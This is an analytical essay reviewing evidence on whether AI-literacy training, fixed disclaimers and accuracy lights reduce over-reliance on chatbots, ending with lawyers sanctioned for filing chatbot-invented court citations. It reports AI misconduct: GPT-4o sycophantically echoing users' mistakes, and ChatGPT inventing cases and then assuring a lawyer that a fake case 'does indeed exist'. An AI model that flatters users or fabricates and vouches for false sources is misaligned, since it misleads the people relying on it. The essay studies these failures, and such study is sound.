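Both groups with GPT-4 did clearly worse than the group without it, so the training didn't prevent the drop in performance. It is less certain that the training made the drop larger. The gap of about 11 points between the two GPT-4 groups is significant only at the 10% level, and a 95% interval runs from about 22 points worse with training to 1 point better. The results also come from a single business case. BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* overstates this evidence when it presents as a finding that trained consultants did "considerably worse".

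The training covered more than the overview of prompt engineering described in the journal article. According to BCG, it took about 30 minutes. Consultants learned good practice, saw an example and then tried GPT-4 on a task they had just completed without it. Those who were about to do the brand case also saw GPT-4 fail at reasoning, and the trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such problems. The warning evidently wasn't enough, even though it came shortly before the task.

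BCG's suggested explanation is that training made the consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. A study described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* provides some support, since people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. But nobody assigned those people to learn about AI, so they may have been more confident to begin with.

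The practice task could have added to the consultants' confidence. It concerned the same clothing company and asked which sales channel to focus on. If GPT-4 handled it well, the consultants had a recent success to weigh against the trainers' warning.

The trained group may also have read less of the material themselves. They finished about five minutes sooner than the group given GPT-4 without training, a statistically more reliable difference than the one in correct answers. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". Someone who is good at prompting can get a finished recommendation faster and has less reason to read the interview notes, which contained the crucial details. But the trained group could also have been quicker just because they were more practised with the tool.

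The training did help on work that GPT-4 could do. In the other half of the experiment, consultants developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe. Graders gave the trained group an average of 5.86 out of 10, compared with 5.68 for those who had GPT-4 but no training and 4.38 for those without AI. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups was small but statistically significant. Both results would make sense if training led people to rely on GPT-4 more, as it may also have done with the physicians. Today's models might well solve the brand case, but relying on them more would still do harm on tasks they get wrong.

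Prompting lessons can also target a particular fault. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught 60 adults with little chatbot experience about *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. The participants completed four imaginary survival scenarios, two before the lesson and two after it. In each, they ranked items, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version.

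All 60 participants watched a short video that introduced sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them five general tips on clear prompting. The other 32 received five tips for avoiding sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

GPT-4o tended to repeat people's mistakes. The more items a participant chose that experts would not have, the more of those items appeared in the model's advice. After the lesson on sycophancy, GPT-4o was much less likely than after the general lesson to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had (odds ratio 0.26). But it was no less likely to include the item somewhere in its list, and participants' final rankings were no closer to the experts'.

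Koyuturk and colleagues' results show only that GPT-4o copied the order of the mistakes less closely after the lesson, although they say in their summary that it "significantly improved AI advice". The reduction may be partly luck, because the group that learned about sycophancy started with more closely matching rankings on a related measure, which left more room for the match to fall. The study was small and could have missed a moderate improvement in the final rankings. Still, users who ask for criticism also have to recognise whether it is good, and prompting tips don't teach that.

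### Which content helps

The studies don't separate practice in checking, facts and prompting tips clearly enough to show that the practice works and the other two don't.

| Lesson | Facts about AI | Prompting | Practice in checking | Length | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **French workshop** | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 hours | 2 days later |
| **Estonian text** | Yes | Written advice | No | 4 minutes | Straight afterwards |
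| **BCG training** | Warnings and an example | Yes | Possibly, on one case | 30 minutes | Same session |
| **Sycophancy videos** | Yes | Yes | No | Two short videos | Same session |
| **Role-play game** | Yes | No | No | 15 minutes | Same session |

The French workshop was the only one in which people repeatedly judged answers and acted on their judgement. It was also by far the longest and taught prompting, so its effect could have come from judging answers, learning to prompt, the extra time, or having a teacher and classmates in the room.

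The choice of test also affects the results, because people usually do better on tests that resemble their training. Clerc and colleagues tested pupils on actions much like those they had practised, while Puppart and Aru gave pupils general advice and then tested them on maths puzzles. A workshop on checking prompts might have done no more than the Estonian text to help pupils find an error in a maths solution.

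There is still good reason to expect practice in checking answers to help more than learning only to prompt. A better prompt improves the answer but doesn't show the user whether it is right. Someone who learns only to prompt may take an answer more seriously because they put effort into the question. Practice in checking at least gives people experience of finding that a convincing answer was wrong.

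Researchers could test this by giving three groups sessions of equal length. One group would practise improving prompts, another would look for planted errors in finished answers and learn after each attempt whether they were right, and the third would do something unrelated. All three would then judge a mixture of right and wrong answers on a new subject.

### Better judgement or less acceptance

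A lesson can reduce over-reliance just by making people accept less, without improving their judgement. To tell whether judgement has improved, researchers have to measure how often people accept good material as well as bad. The two school studies measured both, though the French study looked at whether pupils accepted prompts and the Estonian study at whether they accepted answers.

| | Good material accepted | Bad material accepted | Difference |
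|---|---|---|---|
| **France, taught** | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 points |
| **France, untaught** | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |
| **Estonia, taught** | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
| **Estonia, untaught** | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |

In both countries, the taught pupils accepted both good and bad material less often. The French lesson mostly reduced acceptance of bad prompts, as a teacher would want, while the Estonian lesson mostly reduced acceptance of right answers. The gap between acceptance of good and bad material widened by about 10 points in France and narrowed by about 10 in Estonia, but neither change is statistically reliable.

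Clerc and colleagues also used a standard index of how well people distinguish two kinds of thing:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of good prompts that a pupil accepted and $F$ the share of underspecified ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A pupil who accepts both kinds equally often gets a $d'$ of 0, however many they accept. A pupil who accepts 84% of the good prompts and 50% of the others gets about 1. The average $d'$ was 0.53 for taught pupils and 0.28 for untaught ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The French result is promising evidence that taught pupils were more discerning, but they may mostly have been more cautious about all prompts.

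Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their game seems to build general resistance. Players were less likely to be persuaded in all three scenarios, including the appeal for Save the Children. Among people who agreed to pay, players promised more than the video group to the charity ($72 versus $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 versus $61). That pattern would be sensible, but the money was imaginary and the averages exclude everyone who refused.

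The BCG training may instead have made people accept more of the model's answers. If a prompting course makes people keener to use a model and a list of its failures makes them warier, the two could even cancel out, leaving people no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Telling people to be more sceptical of AI advice does not reliably help. In an experiment by Peters and Scharlau, described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, people classified images with the help of an AI system whose advice got worse during the experiment. Asking them to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

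Some people already rely on AI too little. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied 315 conversations in which American university students used ChatGPT for quiz questions in late 2023. The students were still unfamiliar with it and relied on it little overall, so a lesson about hallucinations would probably have been the wrong one for them.

As models improve, general caution also leads people to reject more right answers for each wrong one they avoid. Suppose a lesson had the same effect as the Estonian one, with people accepting 7 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and 18 points fewer of the right ones. If half the answers are wrong, people reject about two and a half extra right answers for every wrong one they avoid. If only 5% are wrong, they reject nearly 50. That might be worthwhile for a drug dose, where rejecting an answer means looking it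 up and accepting a wrong one could kill somebody, but most people would soon stop being so cautious about everyday questions.

### How long the effects last

None of these studies retested people later. The longest gap between a lesson and a test was two days, for the French pupils, and Clerc and colleagues explicitly make no claim of lasting learning. Many people can follow advice they heard an hour ago, but it is much harder to remember it three months later, when a chatbot has been right the last 40 times.

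One longer study is discouraging, though it tested help from a chatbot and not a course. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they tried to identify false content. They did much better while a chatbot helped correct their mistakes. But the corrections didn't teach them to identify false content on their own, and their accuracy when judging new items alone after using the chatbot fell steadily from the first session to the last. The paper suggests that people had come to depend on the chatbot or were tired by that stage of each session.

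Lessons about a particular model can also go out of date. The Estonian pupils read that ChatGPT struggles with simple logic, and the BCG consultants saw GPT-4 fail at reasoning. Both were reasonable at the time, but someone who still believed them in late 2026 would reject a lot of good work. The habit of asking a follow-up question when an answer is incomplete should stay useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on which mistakes the current model makes.

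A school could test whether such a habit lasts by repeating the French test after three months with new problems, and giving half the taught pupils a 15-minute refresher beforehand. The repeat test should also include some answers that are complete and well written but false, which pupils can't catch just by noticing that something is missing.

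## Warnings and accuracy signals shown beside the answer

A notice beside every answer is there even when users have forgotten their training. A standing disclaimer might make them more careful in general, but it can't show them which answers to check. An accuracy signal, such as a coloured light, changes with the estimated chance that the answer is right.

### Disclaimers in answers to health questions

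In 2022, a chatbot would sometimes tell people who asked about their health that it wasn't a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models released from 2022 to 2025 did this. They asked each language model 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, on subjects such as drug interactions and mental health. They gave models that could read images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They submitted every question and image three times.

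Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the written questions from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. These averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and most of the 2024 average seems to come from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer 57.2% of the time. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one.

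Sharma and colleagues report that the share of image answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of its other image answers. A simple average of the rates for the four 2025 models is about 10%, so the rate seems to have halved.

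The results also depend on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" but not suggestions to see a doctor. Those suggestions may be more useful, since someone with chest pain needs advice to call an ambulance more than a reminder that the tool is an AI. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that models answered highly urgent questions almost exclusively with explicit or urgent referrals.

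Other researchers have found much higher rates. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain, including every answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but in only 28% of answers to questions with images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found hardly any in the model's image answers by late 2024. The questions and definitions differed, so the 0.97% figure shouldn't be read as the rate for all health answers.

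There is little sign that models add disclaimers mainly when they are likely to be wrong, as they would need to for a disclaimer inside an answer to work as an accuracy signal. GPT-4 Turbo included disclaimers for 34% of all mammograms and 52% of those most suspicious for cancer, so its disclaimers partly tracked how serious the finding was. That is useful because mistakes about serious illness do more harm, but it doesn't help a patient judge whether a particular answer is wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye cases and found almost no linear correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

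Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the question. If every answer has one, readers can't use its presence to judge an answer, so any benefit has to come from how it is adapted to the question.

### A health product that is not for diagnosis

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, calling it "a dedicated experience in ChatGPT designed for health and wellness", according to You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*. Medical Brief, a South African news site, says ChatGPT displays this notice under medical conversations: "This tool is not intended for medical diagnosis or treatment."

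This is clearer than Microsoft's warning about "important advice", but it leaves out one of the most common reasons people ask. Someone who wants to know whether a pain can wait until Monday isn't asking for a diagnosis or treatment. You Can Know Things describes a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in half of the emergencies it assessed. The rate may be lower in ordinary use, because a model that must pick one of four options can score badly even if it would recommend emergency care when answering freely. Still, a notice about the product's limits should cover the decision to seek care, since users will ask about it.

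### Experiments with fixed notices

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning worded almost exactly like the one ChatGPT users see. They gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other. Half the students also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

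The title overstates the findings. These students rarely followed ChatGPT, so the warning had little over-reliance to reduce. The 95% interval for the warning's effect on the odds of changing a diagnosis runs from a reduction of about half to an increase of more than two and a half times. The researchers also deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so ChatGPT's advice was neither right nor wrong, and the experiment can't show whether the warning improved anyone's judgement.

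*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used both right and wrong advice. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered first alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. For some, the advice ended with a fixed reminder to verify it. Others saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, or had to work out the recommended answer from hints.

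The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice alone** | 66% | 56% |
| **Fixed reminder** | 71% | 44% |
| **Uncertain words highlighted** | 52% | 38% |
| **Answer only hinted at** | 58% | 37% |

Only the plain reminder significantly improved the ratio of good switches to bad ones (p = 0.04). But this result comes from two questions, it didn't appear again with the jars, and the researchers made enough comparisons that one could easily reach p = 0.04 by chance. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

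The highlighting shows that a changing signal is not necessarily better than a fixed one. It marked words in strong red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A word may get a low probability because the model is uncertain about the fact or because several other words would have worked equally well. Participants saw a lot of red but couldn't tell from it whether the answer was wrong, and they seem to have responded by trusting all the advice less.

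In an experiment reported in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a fixed warning that responses "may contain inaccurate information" lowered participants' accuracy ratings of false answers but had no significant effect on their ratings of true ones. The 419 participants rated 18 answers written by GPT-3.5, of which six were true, six contained subtle inventions and six contained glaring ones. The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of false answer, but its effect was tiny compared with that of the content itself. Participants only had to rate the answers, not act on them.

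In health conversations, the content of the answer also seems to matter more than the disclaimer. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a health chatbot, seven of them with disclaimers. For those seven, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4%, after sound advice about a rash, to 88.7%, after a claim that heartburn is never dangerous. They didn't vary the disclaimers independently of the advice, so they couldn't measure the disclaimers' effect.

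### When an organisation puts its name on the chatbot

The housing assistant would carry the city's name, which may make residents less inclined to doubt it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies to find out how people respond when such an adviser makes something up. Most of the studies tested other kinds of AI, and the reviewers found too little research on branded advisers to say how much the name matters.

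A warning is supposed to make the user doubt the answer, check it, and then decide whether to rely on it. Most of the studies measured only the last step, which makes it hard to tell whether a warning failed because a resident ignored it or because the resident took it seriously but had no easy way to check the answer.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, though they're among the easiest for an organisation to add. Cited sources work better, apparently because they make answers easier to check. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also look promising. In one of the reviewed studies, they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

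A notice may not protect the organisation. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the airline's website had the correct information elsewhere. Under the same reasoning, a warning about possible mistakes would probably do little to protect a city whose assistant misstated a deadline, if that warning were the only safeguard.

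### A traffic light for 72 physicians

The best test of a changing signal comes from Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who had earlier planted errors in the advice given to 44 physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the team asked 72 physicians with AI training to work through six written cases. All could consult prepared advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the advice for three cases. The control group saw only the advice, while the others also saw two cues when they opened it.

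The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a figure that stayed the same throughout. A rating for the particular case appeared below it as a number and a coloured light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging three models' stated confidence in the advice. The trial's registration, also titled *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three models rating the advice had also produced it.

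If $\bar{c}$ is the average confidence and $b$ is ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, the rule for the light was:

$$\text{colour} = \begin{cases} \text{red} & \text{if } \bar{c} < b \\ \text{orange} & \text{if } b \le \bar{c} < 100\% \\ \text{green} & \text{if } \bar{c} = 100\% \end{cases}$$

If the benchmark accuracy is 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% give a red light because their average, 80%, is below the benchmark. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% give an orange light because green requires 100% from all three models. The panel showed its standard warning about AI even when the light was green.

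Physicians shown the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who weren't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016), so the true gain could be barely noticeable or very large. In the trial of 44 physicians, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, faulty advice lowered scores by an estimated 14 points. The cues may have prevented about half of that kind of damage, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and neither measured this directly.

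The score covers all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three with errors, it was about 15 points in each. Physicians could also have gained on the three sound cases, if a reassuring rating persuaded them to accept advice they would otherwise have rejected. Or they could have lost a little on the sound cases and gained more on those with errors.

### Why the trial can't say which cue worked

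One group saw both the benchmark figure and the light, and the other saw neither, so the 7.6-point difference measures their combined effect. Both cues might have helped, or only one. One could even have done harm that the other outweighed.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which information about a system's accuracy increased people's reliance on it. A physician who reads that ChatGPT scores 90% on medical tests may well trust it more, even though the researchers intended the figure as a reminder that ChatGPT is fallible.

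The accuracy figure may not describe the user's situation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports that people using a chatbot identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without one. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the models alone scored 94.9% on the same cases. Physicians would presumably use the advice better than the public did, but a benchmark score still measures how the model performs without a user.

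I suspect the light accounted for most of the effect, because the benchmark figure was the same for good and bad advice. The benchmark could still have helped by giving physicians something to compare the case's rating with. In a trial where half the advice is faulty, even a cue that only made physicians warier could raise their scores.

A trial with four groups (no cue, the benchmark alone, the light alone, and both) would separate the effects of the two cues. If the cues work independently, 72 physicians would be enough to estimate each cue's effect about as precisely as the original trial estimated their combined effect. Detecting an effect half as large for each cue would require nearly 400. A fifth group with a fixed disclaimer would also be useful, since the trial did not compare the light with this cheaper notice, which most products already have. In the meantime, the planned analysis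 of results by colour would help identify a general increase in caution, which should appear under every colour.

### When the light is wrong

A warning light beside an answer can turn red for correct advice or green for wrong advice. How much each error matters depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong advice and 20% of correct advice. These rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any light that makes some mistakes.

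| Per 1,000 pieces of advice | Half the advice is wrong, as in the trial | 5% of the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Red lights** | 500 | 230 |
| **Red lights beside wrong advice** | 400 (80%) | 40 (17%) |
| **Wrong advice without a red light** | 100 | 10 |

The red light is usually right in the trial, but it is usually a false alarm in a hospital where ChatGPT rarely errs. Physicians there would have good reason to take it less seriously, and they would then pay less attention to the 40 real errors.

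The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would be in practice. The researchers altered advice that ChatGPT had written, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, and it would often be just as confident when asked to rate them. The other two models could share the mistake if they learned from similar medical texts, and averaging the three ratings helps much less when all three are wrong for the same reason.

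An average can also hide disagreement. With a benchmark of 75%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 40% give the same orange light as three ratings of 80%. A physician would probably want to know that one model gave a rating of only 40%. Showing the lowest rating beside the average would be a simple fix.

The strict rule for green is a sensible precaution because most mistakes that aren't marked red should at least be marked orange. But if nearly every case is orange, the light is little more informative than a fixed disclaimer shown with every answer.

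Nobody has tested what physicians do when such a light is green and the advice is wrong. The nearest evidence is the experiment with 27 radiologists described by Sánchez, in which wrong suggestions sharply lowered accuracy. The researchers had first shown them ten correct suggestions to build trust. A light that has been right ten times in a row might also build trust. Researchers could test this by deliberately showing the wrong colour for a few cases and comparing physicians' answers with those of colleagues who see the same advice without a light.

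### Whether users would keep paying attention

People tend to stop noticing alarms that are usually false, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that it could weaken the effect of their reminder. None of these experiments could detect it, because participants saw only three to 18 answers in a single session. Someone who uses ChatGPT at work sees its notice thousands of times a year. Microsoft offers an option to put Copilot's disclaimer in bold, which makes it harder to miss at first, but people may still stop noticing it because it appears beside every answer.

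It is also unclear whom a notice could reach. *The Decision to Verify* used a browser extension to record which web pages 199 people visited while they answered questions with a chatbot. Some checked everything, which makes a fixed notice redundant for them, while others checked nothing and may never read one. In *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), 67% of 153 frequent chatbot users surveyed said that they double-check information before acting on it. I give the browser records more weight because people tend to overstate good habits and most of the survey's respondents were students, many of them in computing or engineering.

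There is limited evidence that fixed warnings make people reject good answers. Nahar and colleagues found no significant loss of belief in true answers, and the reminder in Bo and colleagues' experiment didn't reduce the use of correct advice on the logic questions. The highlighted words did have this effect in the jar task, where they significantly reduced how often people fully adopted helpful estimates, from 47% to 30%. Participants also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, although its content was the same.

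Fixed notices therefore look weak rather than harmful. An accuracy light could do more good, but also more harm if it is often wrong, so it is a poor choice for a maker that hasn't measured how often the light's ratings are correct on the kinds of questions its users ask.

The city could use a simpler method for its housing assistant. Before launch, it would test the assistant on each kind of question. If answers about documents were nearly always right but answers about household changes were often wrong, it would put a notice beside only the answers about household changes, with the reason for the notice, a link to the rule and a caseworker's phone number. Residents would see the notice rarely enough to pay attention to it, and they could then check the rule or call the caseworker.

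## Lawyers who filed citations invented by chatbots

Lawyers who trust a wrong answer can lose their reputation, whereas participants in a laboratory study risk very little. Lawyers have to name the earlier court decisions that support their arguments, and their opponents have good reason to look those decisions up. Since 2023, judges, bar associations and law firms have repeatedly warned lawyers that chatbots invent court decisions, but some lawyers still cite invented decisions in their filings.

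### Mata v. Avianca

The case that made the problem widely known began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted court decisions showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the treaty's two-year time limit. *Mata v. Avianca*, the sanctions order that federal judge Castel wrote in June 2023, reconstructs what Schwartz did next.

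Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family but had never used it, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine".

Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit. ChatGPT answered that this depended on the country's law, then stated that bankruptcy did pause it, without citing any cases. Schwartz followed up with requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made the cases up. The research prompts that Castel quotes all assumed that the cases existed, much like the false-premise questions in the Phare tests, and none asked whether any court had ruled this way.

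One of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint that the airline refused to let him board. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had seen only ChatGPT's excerpts of the decision. He searched for the full text, couldn't find it, and later told the court he had thought it might be unpublished. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury after reading it for flow and large grammatical errors.

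Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. When Judge Castel ordered copies, LoDuca submitted excerpts that Schwartz had compiled from ChatGPT.

At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. Schwartz gave two accounts of how this reply affected him. In May 2023 he implied that it had reassured him. In June he said that he had already suspected the case was fake, and that the reply confirmed ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel counted the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

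The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge named as the author of a fake decision. He also wrote that the record would have looked different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. Over-reliance on ChatGPT is a good explanation for the first filing, but a much weaker one for why the lawyers kept defending the cases in the following weeks, when they had good reason to doubt them.

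Schwartz's main misunderstanding was believing that ChatGPT searched a collection of real documents. A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes might not have corrected this. A notice that ChatGPT could not look up court decisions would have been more useful.

Lawyers have since made similar mistakes with specialised tools. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that a legal AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. It wasn't, and nonexistent authorities appeared across eight filings. Vendors may encourage such beliefs. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), most of the main vendors overstated how well their products dealt with hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly. A 2025 article cited in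 UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported that even tools that retrieve real legal documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected these cases since April 2025. His *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough, though he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

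Some entries in the collection fit these rules only loosely. One early entry, from Manchester, is based on a report in a legal magazine, and it is unclear whether the court made a formal decision. In another, a court fined a Brazilian lawyer for filing a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

The database held 129 cases around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 a year later. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. But the number of new cases per quarter has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 new cases a little over halfway through, and at that pace would have roughly 200 in total.

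Part of this fall may disappear, because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. In May 2026 he told Scientific American (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*) that the rate had levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but by November his count for the first quarter was 462. The total rose by 150 between 10 October, when the legal software company Vaquill recorded 2,184 cases, and 23 November. Only 117 cases belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions seem to come from earlier quarters.

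Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, but the evidence on free chatbots is less encouraging. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o and hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with 15 citations would contain about one hallucinated citation on average. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.1, so Charlotin may still be right about the second half of 2026.

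Another possibility is that the mistakes have become harder to catch. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a US appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law. An opponent can expose an invented case with one search, but has to read a real case to find that the filing misquotes or misstates it.

### What the counts cannot show

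About 60% of the 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June 2026 involved people representing themselves rather than lawyers, according to UNC Law Library. These people have probably never read a bar association's guidance or taken a firm's course, so the total is a poor measure of whether warnings to lawyers work. Even the roughly 420 American cases involving lawyers include only those who were caught.

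Three counts from the same week in June illustrate how much the total depends on who is counting. UNC Law Library counted the notices that Westlaw and Lexis attach to decisions discussing suspected fake citations.

| American cases, early June 2026 | Federal courts | State courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Charlotin's database** | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| **Lexis** | 673 | 216 | 889 |
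| **Westlaw** | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Charlotin's and Westlaw's counts are fairly close for federal courts, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. The United States accounted for 68% of Charlotin's cases in October 2026, partly because its court records are easier to search. A separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 cases that month, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

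The biggest gap is that nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Suppose they filed 1,000 such briefs in one year, 20 of them with fake cases, and 5,000 the next year, 50 of them with fake cases. The number of briefs with fake cases would have more than doubled, while the error rate halved. Use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

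Detection has probably improved too, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and have software to help. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Fortune (2026) reported a rise from two or three cases a month before his project began to about five a day, though some of that increase must come from his project looking for them.

Changes in the count, including its recent fall, therefore don't prove whether warnings work. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". For comparison, American federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, though most of those provide no evidence about AI.

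### Firms that had already warned their lawyers

Individual cases show more about how warnings fail. In May 2025, the law firm Butler Snow filed two motions with five false citations from ChatGPT in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. The court's sanctions order, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), describes in unusual detail what went wrong.

In June 2023, Butler Snow warned all its lawyers by email that a language model's output can look perfectly researched and still be "wholly inaccurate". They needed written permission from the head of their practice group to use such a tool for research, and had to check every result by traditional methods.

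Matthew Reeves, a partner, knew about these limits and ignored them. He first asked ChatGPT about diets, family trips and colleges for his son, and later used it for background research at work. For the two motions, he asked it for cases supporting two routine points of law and pasted in the results without checking them.

Two other lawyers could have caught the mistake. William Cranford, who signed and filed the motions, checked Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors, but he didn't normally check citations his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who headed the group, skimmed one motion and did not review the other. Neither knew that the citations came from ChatGPT.

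Judge Anna Manasco disqualified all three lawyers from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that they also had to send the order to their clients and to the judges in all their pending cases. Manasco called the modest fines in earlier cases "insufficient deterrents". She did not punish the firm because it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct, but its warnings made Reeves's conduct look worse.

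Butler Snow noted that real cases supported the points Reeves had made. Manasco refused to give the lawyers credit for this, because doing so would make unverified AI more tempting to lawyers "who are already confident in their legal conclusion". This concern is sensible, because someone who expects a particular answer has little reason to check it.

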